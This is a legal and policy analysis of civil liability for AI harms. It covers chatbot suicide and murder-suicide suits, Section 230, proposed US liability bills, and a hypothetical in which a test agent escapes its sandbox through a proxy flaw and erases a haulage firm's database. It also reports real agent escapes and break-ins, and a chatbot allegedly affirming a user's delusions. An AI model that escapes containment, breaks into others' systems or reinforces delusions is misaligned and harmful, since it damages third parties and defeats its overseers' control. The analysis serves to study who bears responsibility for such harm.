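Causation is even harder to prove when a user deliberately harms someone else. Courts traditionally treat a third party's crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue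 alongside the state one, as Legal Newsline reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm, but he did not decide either question. The state court has since combined the Adams case with a dozen others, and Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October.

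The same rule would matter if a terrorist used a model to make a biological weapon. Developers test for this danger, so they could hardly call it unforeseeable. But the victims' families would have to prove that the model made a real difference, which would be difficult if the terrorist also had textbooks and a laboratory.

### Purely financial loss

Under the economic loss rule, courts usually refuse to compensate someone for money lost through a stranger's carelessness unless it also injured them or damaged their property. If a careless neighbour burns down a bakery, the baker can recover the cost of the building and the sales she loses while it is closed, but a café across the road that loses customers because the fire brigade has shut the street normally gets nothing.

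California's Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* in 2019. A leak had driven thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The court rejected the claims, partly because one accident can reduce the income of an almost unlimited number of people. The rule has exceptions, mostly for people who had some special dealings with the defendant. It matters for AI because an agent that breaks into a company's computers may cause enormous losses without physically damaging anything.

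### Is software a product?

Under product liability law, a plaintiff may not have to prove that the maker was careless. A product has a design defect if its design is unreasonably dangerous, as when a car's fuel tank tends to explode in minor collisions. But many courts find a design defective only if the maker could have used a reasonable, safer one, which comes close to requiring proof of carelessness. A plaintiff can also bring a failure-to-warn claim, arguing that the maker didn't tell people about a danger.

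The law has traditionally defined a product as a tangible item that someone sells, such as a chair or a water heater. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including those in video games and Dungeons & Dragons books, but they disagree about apps. The Florida district court cites a California state judge who found Facebook more like a service, and a federal judge in California who let product claims over particular features of social media apps proceed.

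Conway took the second approach. She treated the Character.AI app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its designers shape its behaviour mainly by training it to produce some words instead of others.

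UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists further obstacles to proving a defect: the opacity of AI systems, the way they change after release and the number of companies involved. A plaintiff might have her expert rerun the conversation on a version with better safeguards, but the model may answer differently each time, or the developer may have withdrawn the original. She would also have to show that the safer version was still useful.

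A plaintiff who claims failure to warn must prove that a warning would have changed what happened. Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known how dangerous it was, and that allegation was enough at that stage. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who didn't read the existing warnings would lose. For agents, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a vendor could be at fault for not telling business customers that its agent might enter other companies' systems on its own.

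Conway also let claims proceed against Google, which had allegedly contributed technology to the app, supplied essential computing power and known from its own research that the underlying model was dangerous. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. UIC Law Library describes the decision as part of a significant shift in judicial thinking, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one trial judge's ruling on allegations. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

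### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output because users have a right to receive speech. Judge Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case settled, which leaves the question for another court.

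Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, might also protect AI developers from liability. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. A company loses this protection for any content it helps create, even in part. Developers might argue that a chatbot only rearranges other people's text in response to a user's request.

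*St. Clair v. X.AI* could test that argument. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer, alleges that users got xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of her into sexually explicit images. She sued xAI but none of the users, as Stone explains in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Her claims include design defect, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance. According to The Verge, she argues that Section 230 doesn't apply because Grok's images are xAI's own creation.

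She probably has the better argument, since the users typed requests but Grok made the pictures. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point about AI-generated text at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, although the court decided that case without ruling on Section 230. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in California did apply Section 230 when an AI system had allegedly picked a user's account for suspension (Morrison Foerster, 2025). But the suspension was a decision about whether to host a user, so the ruling offers little guidance on content an AI system produces.

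### Contract terms

So far the courts in St. Clair's case have mostly dealt with where it should be heard. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York refused her request for immediate relief, Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). By July the judge had refused to pause the case's transfer to Texas while she challenged the transfer in an appeals court, according to Mealey's in *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Meanwhile xAI sued her, claiming she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. In October a Texas judge refused to dismiss that suit, Clough reported in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* (2026).

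These clauses don't always work. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California refused to enforce one because Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give users clear enough notice of it. A contract also normally binds only the people who agreed to it. KQED describes another deepfake suit against xAI in which one plaintiff does not appear to have used X.

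Between businesses, contract terms can matter more than tort law. Software suppliers commonly cap what they owe a customer, often at about a year's fees. Some also require the customer to reimburse (indemnify) them if an outsider sues.

### An escaped agent and a $40 million loss

In California, Oxbow AI, the invented developer from the last section, is testing an agent's hacking skills with the agent's safeguards switched off. The test environment connects to the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic, which Oxbow bought from a supplier. The agent finds an unknown flaw in the proxy, uses it to get out of the test environment and breaks into Harrow Freight, a haulage company that has never dealt with Oxbow. It erases Harrow's booking database, and Harrow can't take orders for nine days.

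Harrow spends $6 million investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems. It loses $22 million in profits during the outage and another $12 million because customers leave afterwards.

Harrow has a good argument that Oxbow was negligent, so The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* is too pessimistic when it describes victims of escaped agents as having no obvious recourse. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also got out through a flaw in a proxy, during a test with reduced guardrails. After that incident, Oxbow could hardly call an escape unforeseeable, even if nobody knew about this particular flaw. Harrow would want to know who approved the test, what they knew and why they left the connection open. California law would stop Oxbow from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously.

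The harder question is whether Harrow lost something that negligence law protects. If the erased database counts as damaged property, Harrow is like the baker and can claim the profits it lost as a result. If it doesn't, Harrow is like the café. The law is unsettled, and the closest well-known cases are about insurance policies. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that "physical damage" included computers losing their data and functions. A California appeals court held in *Ward General Insurance v. Employers Fire* (2003) that losing a database was not a "direct physical loss". Neither case decides what counts as damage in negligence, but a defendant could cite the California decision against Harrow.

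Harrow's other main option is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which lets victims sue for some financial losses.

| Harrow's loss | Negligence, if erased data is damaged property | Negligence, if it is not | Hacking law, if Oxbow intended the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million to investigate and rebuild | Recoverable | Probably not | Recoverable |
| $22 million in profits during the outage | Recoverable | Probably not | Recoverable |
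| $12 million from customers who left | Recoverable, but hard to prove | Probably not | Doubtful |

If a jury accepted the whole $40 million but found Harrow 20% at fault for ignoring a security update, Harrow would get $32 million. Under California's rules, it could collect all of that from Oxbow, even if the proxy's supplier was partly to blame. Oxbow would then have to pursue the supplier.

The hacking claim would avoid the economic loss rule, but Harrow would probably lose on intent. Cohen and colleagues argue that disabling safeguards while leaving a network connection could be reckless, but the provision they rely on requires intentional access as well as reckless damage. Robert Morris, whose 1988 worm led to an early conviction under the law, meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas Oxbow meant to keep its agent contained. Techdirt's *negligence* page reports general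 agreement that the OpenAI and Anthropic escapes are unlikely to violate the law, partly because no human decided to break in. The statute also bars civil claims for negligent software design, though Harrow could reply that its complaint is about how Oxbow ran the test.

An appeals court decision helps Harrow on a narrower point. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI shopping assistant off Amazon. It held that on those facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The court stressed that the assistant relied on the user's direction (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Oxbow set its agent's task, so Harrow could argue that Oxbow was in the user's position, but Harrow would still have to prove that Oxbow intended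 the access.

Harrow's remaining claims look weaker:

- Product liability normally requires a product that someone has put on the market, and Oxbow was still testing the agent.
- Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Calo's view suggests they would resist extending it to AI, and it mainly covers physical harm.
- The proxy's supplier did sell a product. But Harrow would have to show that the flaw was a defect, and would face the same dispute over erased data. The supplier could add that it never offered the proxy as a cage for a hacking agent.
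- A cloud company that only rented Oxbow standard computing services would be hard to reach. The aiding claim against Google in *Garcia* depended on allegations of actual knowledge and help tailored to the developer.

Harrow would probably survive a motion to dismiss if the judge thought erased data might be property. Oxbow would then have good reason to settle before a jury saw its internal messages, but for less than $40 million.

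The result could be quite different if one of Oxbow's customers had been running the agent. Harrow could sue the customer for deploying it carelessly, and Oxbow for designing it badly. If only the customer were liable to Harrow, for $32 million, and its contract capped what it could recover from Oxbow at a year's fees of $2 million, the customer would bear at least $30 million.

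## What would the proposed liability laws change?

Most of the proposed liability laws would settle questions that injured people now have to litigate, such as whether software is a product. In the hypothetical case, where Oxbow AI's escaped agent caused the haulage company Harrow Freight to lose $40 million, Harrow would probably gain most from a bill that extends the federal hacking law. The strictest proposal would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, but mainly for disasters far larger than Harrow's. A few proposals would instead protect developers from lawsuits.

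*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents, so the White House's approach may depend on bills like these.

Four proposals show how much the liability bills vary. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to all kinds of AI. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley announced with Senator Chris Murphy in October 2026, deals with hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE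 Act, which NBC News covered in 2025, would shield developers of products used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals.

| Proposal | Who can be sued | For what harm | Standard of fault | Who can sue | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; in some cases deployers, who use or operate the system | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, emotional distress | Carelessness in design or warnings; no fault needed for a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Individuals, classes of individuals, attorneys general | No safer design existed; the danger was obvious; someone else's modification was the sole cause |
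| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Damage or loss from hacking | Developer had reason to know the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards | Victims; attorneys general can seek court orders | Reasonable safeguards were in place |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm above set thresholds | None | Anyone who suffers the harm; the state attorney general | The model did not cause the harm; for published weights, five years have passed |
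| RISE Act | The professional; the developer only in serious cases | Errors in professional services | Developer was reckless or engaged in wilful misconduct | Clients and patients | Developer published the required documentation |

### What the AI LEAD Act covers

The AI LEAD Act has no threshold for compute or revenue. It covers any software that uses machine learning or other computational methods, "whether dynamic or static", and can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions. Read literally, this includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. It also seems to include the proxy through which Oxbow's agent escaped, because a proxy follows fixed rules to decide which traffic to let through. A victim could therefore try to sue the proxy's supplier as an AI developer.

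The bill would let people sue over purely financial losses. It lists "financial or reputational injury" as a separate harm, so developers could no longer rely on the economic loss rule against claims under the bill. That would help someone whose savings an agent had drained. But it would also remove the limit that kept local businesses from suing over the California gas leak. If an agent shut down a payment network for a day, thousands of shops could claim their lost sales, and judges could limit those claims only through the rules on causation.

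A plaintiff has to show that one of four things is more likely than not, and that it caused her harm:

- The developer took too little care over the design. The bill counts training, testing and the choice of training data as design, along with "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product.
- The developer gave inadequate warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen. It doesn't have to warn about an obvious danger, but the bill presumes that dangers are not obvious to users under 18.
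- The product failed to live up to an express warranty, which means any material factual claim or promise about it.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, in a use or misuse that was reasonably foreseeable. The developer is liable here even if it "exercised all possible care".

The warranty ground may cover more than the sponsors expect. If a company writes in a safety report that its agent cannot leave a test environment, that looks like a factual claim about the product, and the bill doesn't require the victim to have read it. Lawyers would probably tell developers to publish less specific reports.

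### Proving a bad design

To win a defective design claim, a plaintiff normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, such as a chatbot that ended conversations about suicide. She does not have to do this if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define that term.

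The phrase comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American product law, which illustrates it with an exploding cigar that sets a man's beard on fire. The maker might be liable even if nobody could design a safer exploding cigar. An equivalent in AI might be an agent that a company sells for breaking into strangers' computers. Judges would probably apply the exception only to products with very little legitimate use, which would exclude most chatbots.

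A plaintiff also doesn't always have to find the specific fault. A jury may infer a defect if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and wasn't caused solely by something else. That would help a company whose AI agent was supposed to sort invoices but deleted the customer records. It would help parents like Adam Raine's less, because a defendant can nearly always point to other possible causes of a suicide.

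The biggest uncertainty is how much strict liability the bill creates. A plaintiff suing on the first ground, carelessness, must show an alternative design. The fourth ground, strict liability, requires no carelessness and has no test of its own for what counts as defective, so a plaintiff who couldn't identify a safer design might use it instead. The developer would reply that Congress can't have meant to make the alternative-design rule so easy to avoid. The plaintiff has a decent answer, since the strict liability clause expressly applies however much care the developer took in "design". Until an appeals court settled this, nobody would know whether the bill made developers strictly liable for their designs or only for faults such as a corrupted copy.

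Under this bill, a product that breaks an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk that the law addresses. If the product obeys the law, the court may take that into account, but the developer could still lose. So if Congress also made safety tests compulsory, passing them would not make a developer immune from liability.

### Developers, customers and contracts

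The bill puts most of the liability on developers. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally uses the system contrary to its intended use and that misuse causes the harm. A hospital that used a scheduling tool to diagnose patients might be liable as a developer. It would not be if it used a diagnostic tool as intended and carelessly ignored the tool's mistakes, although patients could still sue it for malpractice under state law.

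That changes if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then be liable for everything the developer would have owed. An American shop that ran a Chinese company's model could have to pay for a defect it couldn't have found. The bill lets the shop seek reimbursement from the developer, but one that a court can't reach is unlikely to pay. To reduce the problem, the bill would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits, and the attorney general could ask a court to keep out those that didn't. This would work better against a company that sells subscriptions than against one that has already published its model's weights online.

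If the developer is solvent and a party to the case, the court must release a deployer that did nothing to make itself liable. If both contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. The wording is muddled, because joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect all the damages from either party.

Developers and deployers would lose some contractual protection. The bill would make a term unenforceable if it waives a right, rules out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability for harm from the AI system. Ashley St. Clair could use this against xAI's clause requiring lawsuits to be filed in Texas. It would also affect the business contracts described in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), in which a major AI provider makes the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In the version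 of the invented case where a customer runs the agent, the customer loses $32 million, but Oxbow's contract caps its claim at $2 million. A court might well find that cap unreasonable, but the bill leaves the court to decide how large a cap would be acceptable.

### Harm that has already happened

The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. A plaintiff would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For anyone under 18, the four years would not start until they turned 18.

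This could revive claims that have already expired. California generally allows two years to sue for a personal injury. Someone who was injured in June 2024, and knew the cause at once, lost that claim in June 2026. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, she could sue under federal law until June 2028.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* that applying the bill to past conduct raises concerns about due process and fairness. The due process objection is probably weaker. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can generally apply new civil liability to past conduct if it does so clearly, as this bill does. The strength of the fairness objection depends on the ground of liability. Developers already had to take reasonable care in 2024, so holding them to that duty under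 a later law is hardly unfair. They had much less reason to expect strict liability, or claims from strangers who had lost only money.

Barnes & Thornburg also reads the bill as foreclosing arguments under Section 230, because the bill treats AI systems as products. That reading goes too far, since the bill never mentions Section 230 and a developer could still argue that a particular claim treats it as the publisher of someone else's words. Congress also can't settle the First Amendment question by declaring in the bill's findings that the bill's rules don't implicate expressive speech.

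The sponsors' main argument is that liability would give companies an incentive to make safer products. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, argues that companies often rush products to market without designing them for safety, and that the most alarming cases are those in which chatbots have contributed to teenagers' deaths. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin said that letting victims sue would make companies develop products "with safety in mind". *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, supports the bill for much the same reason.

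The proposed laws are less radical than either side's language suggests. According to Leake & Andersson, the sponsors drew partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that usually wants fewer lawsuits against business. Most of the design rules restate those that many state courts already apply to cars and power tools. The proposals depart from existing law by allowing recovery for purely financial loss, limiting contracts and applying to earlier harm.

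### Why Harrow might not be able to use it

It is unclear whether the AI LEAD Act would let a business like Harrow sue. The section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals or their legal representatives, and classes of individuals, and it provides for damages "on behalf of individuals". But the heading of the main liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", and the bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation.

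In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court read "individual" in another federal statute to mean a human being. Oxbow would cite that case and probably win. Someone who ran a haulage business in her own name could sue over the same attack, but Harrow could not because it is a company. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by changing a few words.

With that repair, the bill would let Harrow argue that Oxbow designed the agent carelessly, since design includes testing. It would no longer matter whether the erased database was property, because lost profits are a financial injury, so Harrow could claim the full $40 million. The bill has no rule on a victim's own carelessness, so a court would have to decide whether Harrow's failure to install a security update should still reduce the award to $32 million.

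Harrow couldn't rely on the strict liability ground in any case, because it requires a defect at the time of sale or distribution, and Oxbow hadn't sold or distributed the agent.

### Blackburn's version

Senator Marsha Blackburn put very similar rules into the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that she released on 18 March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes the same mix of negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and the same treatment of deployers that modify or misuse a system. The draft also covers financial harm. If it kept the AI LEAD Act's list of plaintiffs, Harrow would face the same obstacle.

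Blackburn's proposal would add a duty of care for chatbots. Breaching it would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the Federal Trade Commission could act even if no victim sued. The proposal would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment.

The repeal might affect social media companies more than AI developers. Schonander and MacCarthy argue in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) that Section 230 is generally understood not to protect content that a company's own model helps to produce. If they are right, OpenAI would lose little legal protection, but X would lose more because it currently has a defence when users post Grok's images on its platform.

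The liability rules are only a small part of the draft. The draft would also require audits of AI systems for discrimination by political affiliation, as PYMNTS reports, and displace some state AI laws. Democrats who like the liability rules may not want its other provisions.

### Agents that harm strangers

After the Hugging Face breach, legislators began drafting legislation for people like Harrow, who have no relationship with the developer. Rep. Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also reports that the bill aims to make it easier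 to sue for damages.

A law can make such suits easier in several ways, some of which would help Harrow much more than others. A clause stating that developers owe strangers a duty of care would add little, because Harrow already has a good argument that Oxbow was negligent. Under strict liability, Harrow would not have to search Oxbow's records for evidence of carelessness. But even with both changes, Harrow might still recover nothing if the court decided that erased data wasn't property. The CLAIM Act would help Harrow most by making developers pay for lost profits.

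The AI Agent Accountability Act would instead extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Harrow would probably lose under the current law because it couldn't prove intent. MeriTalk reports that the new bill would make a developer liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Oxbow was testing its agent's hacking skills, so it could hardly deny that it knew. Harrow would still have to show that leaving the internet connection open was unreasonable.

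If it succeeded, Harrow could probably recover $28 million, which is everything except the doubtful $12 million from customers who left.

This standard is easier to prove than the recklessness that Hawley outlined in September. "Had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are close to the language of ordinary negligence. That seems sensible for civil liability, because a rule that required actual knowledge would reward a developer for not testing what its agents can do.

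The easier standard is more troubling for criminal liability, because a developer could face charges for something it failed to notice. Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Lawyers and technology specialists on a Congressional Internet Caucus panel warned against assuming criminal intent just because an agent did something unlawful (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Congress could keep the easier standard for damages but require actual knowledge for a prison sentence.

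According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill also covers operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. Legally, only a person can be reckless, so the final text would need to specify whose recklessness counts. The bill wouldn't help people harmed by AI systems in ways other than hacking, such as the families suing over chatbots.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

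The ARCH Act declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, so a frontier developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm that its model caused. It could not argue in its defence that the model acted on its own. The act covers developers that have conducted a training run above 10^26 operations, and four kinds of result count as catastrophic:

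- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state's safety or economic stability
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The act counts deaths and injuries over 12 months across all of one developer's models, which makes it much wider than the frontier safety bills that count harm per incident. If one company's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, every family could claim without proving carelessness. But each family would first have to show that the total had reached 100, and causation would be as hard to prove as it is now.

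A fixed threshold also produces odd results. If a model causes 99 deaths, the victims' families have to prove negligence or a defect, but if it causes 100, none of them do. It makes sense to confine an unusual rule to extraordinary events, but a family's need for compensation doesn't depend on how many other people died, and lawyers would spend a lot of time on cases near the threshold. The act at least leaves all existing claims in place, so victims below the threshold would be no worse off than today.

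Harrow's total loss of $40 million is well below the $1 billion threshold. If lost profits count as property damage, the same agent would have to do the same damage to 26 companies to exceed the threshold. If only the $6 million for investigation and rebuilding counts, it would have to do so to 167.

The infrastructure clause has no dollar threshold. A single haulage company wouldn't normally qualify, but Harrow might if it carried most of the oxygen that the state's hospitals use and the nine-day outage interrupted deliveries. Oxbow would then be strictly liable even though it had never released the agent, because the act covers development as well as release. Oxbow might still dispute Harrow's claim for lost profits, since the act doesn't define "harm" and courts have mostly confined strict liability for dangerous activities to physical damage.

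Future of Life Institute (2026) offers states a companion product liability bill for smaller cases. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless somebody else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could all be liable, each for a share based on what it contributed. The bill also gives courts factors for deciding whether a model is defective. Harrow would probably do better with a negligence claim than a product liability claim, since Oxbow hadn't put its agent on the market.

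### Open weights and the five-year rule

Under the ARCH Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that somebody caused with the weights or a model derived from them within five years of publication. If a company published weights in June 2027 and terrorists used a modified copy to kill 200 people in May 2032, the company would have to pay. The rule would not cover an attack in July 2032.

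The ARCH Act in effect gives every powerful open model an accountable owner for five years. This addresses a real problem, as Keith reports that panellists expected liability to be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to classify AI systems by how risky they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They compare low-risk open models to foxes, which medieval English law tolerated although nobody owned them, and contrast them with wolves, which people tried to eliminate.

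The act puts nearly all the responsibility on that owner, though. It exempts deployers, cloud companies, universities and anyone who adapts a model without being a frontier developer. Suppose a small company deliberately removes a published model's safeguards and sells the result. If a catastrophe follows and kills 200 people, the original developer is strictly liable. Victims would have to sue the small company under other laws, and it is unlikely to be able to pay for that many deaths. A cautious developer would probably stop publishing the weights of its strongest models.

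The ARCH Act and the AI LEAD Act would treat foreign models in almost opposite ways. If an American business ran a Chinese developer's open model and it caused a catastrophe, the victims' claim under the ARCH Act would be against the developer, which might ignore an American judgment. Under the AI LEAD Act, they could collect from the American business. The ARCH Act is fairer to the business, which couldn't have tested the model thoroughly, but it could easily leave the victims with nothing.

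The ARCH Act also voids contract terms that require arbitration, limit liability or make customers reimburse the developer. The ban on arbitration clauses might not survive, because the ARCH Act is a state law and the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules of that kind, including in wrongful death cases. The AI LEAD Act doesn't have this weakness because it is federal, and Congress can override its own statute. Under either act, arbitration clauses wouldn't usually bind bystanders, who usually haven't signed a contract with the developer.

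### Laws that would protect developers

Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors their products make in a professional's work, if they publish documentation about how their models work. The bill is based on the idea that licensed professionals are responsible for their own advice. It would not protect developers in cases of recklessness or wilful misconduct, NBC News reports, and it doesn't apply to self-driving vehicles. Lummis argues that the bill protects innovation while making developers more open.

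If a doctor calculates a child's dose with a carelessly designed AI product that puts the decimal point in the wrong place, the family can today sue both the doctor and the developer. Under the RISE Act, they could normally sue only the doctor. They could still win compensation if the doctor should have spotted the mistake. If even a competent doctor would have missed it, the doctor wasn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the family gets nothing. The documentation might help doctors choose better products, but it is unlikely to reveal one miscalculated dose.

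The bill would not affect Harrow, which wasn't any professional's client. The bill is much narrower than Section 230, which Schonander and MacCarthy call a mistake that lawmakers should not repeat with AI. They credit Section 230 with helping to build the modern internet, but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health.

A state legislature could go further than the early version of California's SB 813 and protect from liability any developer that publishes a safety plan and follows it, unless the developer was reckless. As with compliance audits, a weak plan would then work as well for the developer as a strong one, unless somebody had to approve plans.

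Harrow could lose its whole claim under such a law. Suppose Oxbow's published plan allowed hacking tests with safeguards off as long as all traffic went through a proxy, and Oxbow followed the plan. Harrow would have to prove that somebody at Oxbow knew the proxy might fail and went ahead anyway. After the Hugging Face breach, Harrow might find a message showing this, but under ordinary negligence law it wouldn't need one.

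## Would liability make developers more careful?

Liability would probably make AI developers more careful about harm they could afford to pay for, but it would do much less to make them careful about the largest disasters. A company that expects to pay for an accident has a financial reason to prevent it, and that reason stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company owns.

### When a precaution pays

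The standard test of carelessness comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the cost of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Lawyers call this the Hand formula and write it as B < PL. If an attendant costs $10,000 and removes a one-in-ten chance of $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $20,000 and the owner should hire him.

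*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a more general version. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care and L the loss, the best level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. A company should keep adding precautions until the last dollar it spends prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Better security would cost $50 million a year and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Expected harm would fall by $90 million a year, from $100 million to $10 million, so the security is worth buying.

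Under strict liability, the developer buys the security because it gains the whole $90 million. Under a negligence rule, a court that applied the Hand formula would find the developer careless if it went without the security. The developer therefore expects to pay $100 million a year in damages without the security and none with it, so it buys the security under this rule too.

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much risky activity they encourage. Even with the security, the model causes $10 million of expected harm a year. The developer bears this cost under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. Suppose a second, equally risky deployment would earn the developer $6 million a year after security and other costs. Under negligence the developer would go ahead, even though society would lose an average of $4 million a year. Shavell made the general point in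 a 1980 article, *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*.

Much of the danger from AI depends on decisions that a court is unlikely to call careless, such as how many agents to run or how soon to train a more capable model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favours strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

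### The judgment-proof problem

If the developer can pay only $20 billion, that is all it would lose in a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. The security would cut its expected payments from $20 million a year to $2 million. That saving of $18 million is less than the $50 million the security costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money that the defendant doesn't have. Shavell shows that such companies take too few precautions and do too much of the risky activity.

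The problem is slightly milder under negligence, because adequate care removes all of a company's liability, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. In the example, a developer needs about $56 billion for the security to pay for itself under strict liability, but only $50 billion under negligence. This counts somewhat against bills that would impose strict liability only for catastrophes, although the gap is small and depends on courts being able to tell which precautions were worth taking.

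Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, startups such as Mistral and Cohere could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if their investors were willing to put in more money. He used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when it goes public.

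On paper, Anthropic's shareholders have more than enough at stake to want the security in the example. Much of the value of their shares could vanish after a disaster, just when victims needed it, but the prospect of losing it should still deter shareholders from taking the risk. For the leading companies, the judgment-proof problem now mostly concerns disasters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, while smaller developers face it at much lower losses.

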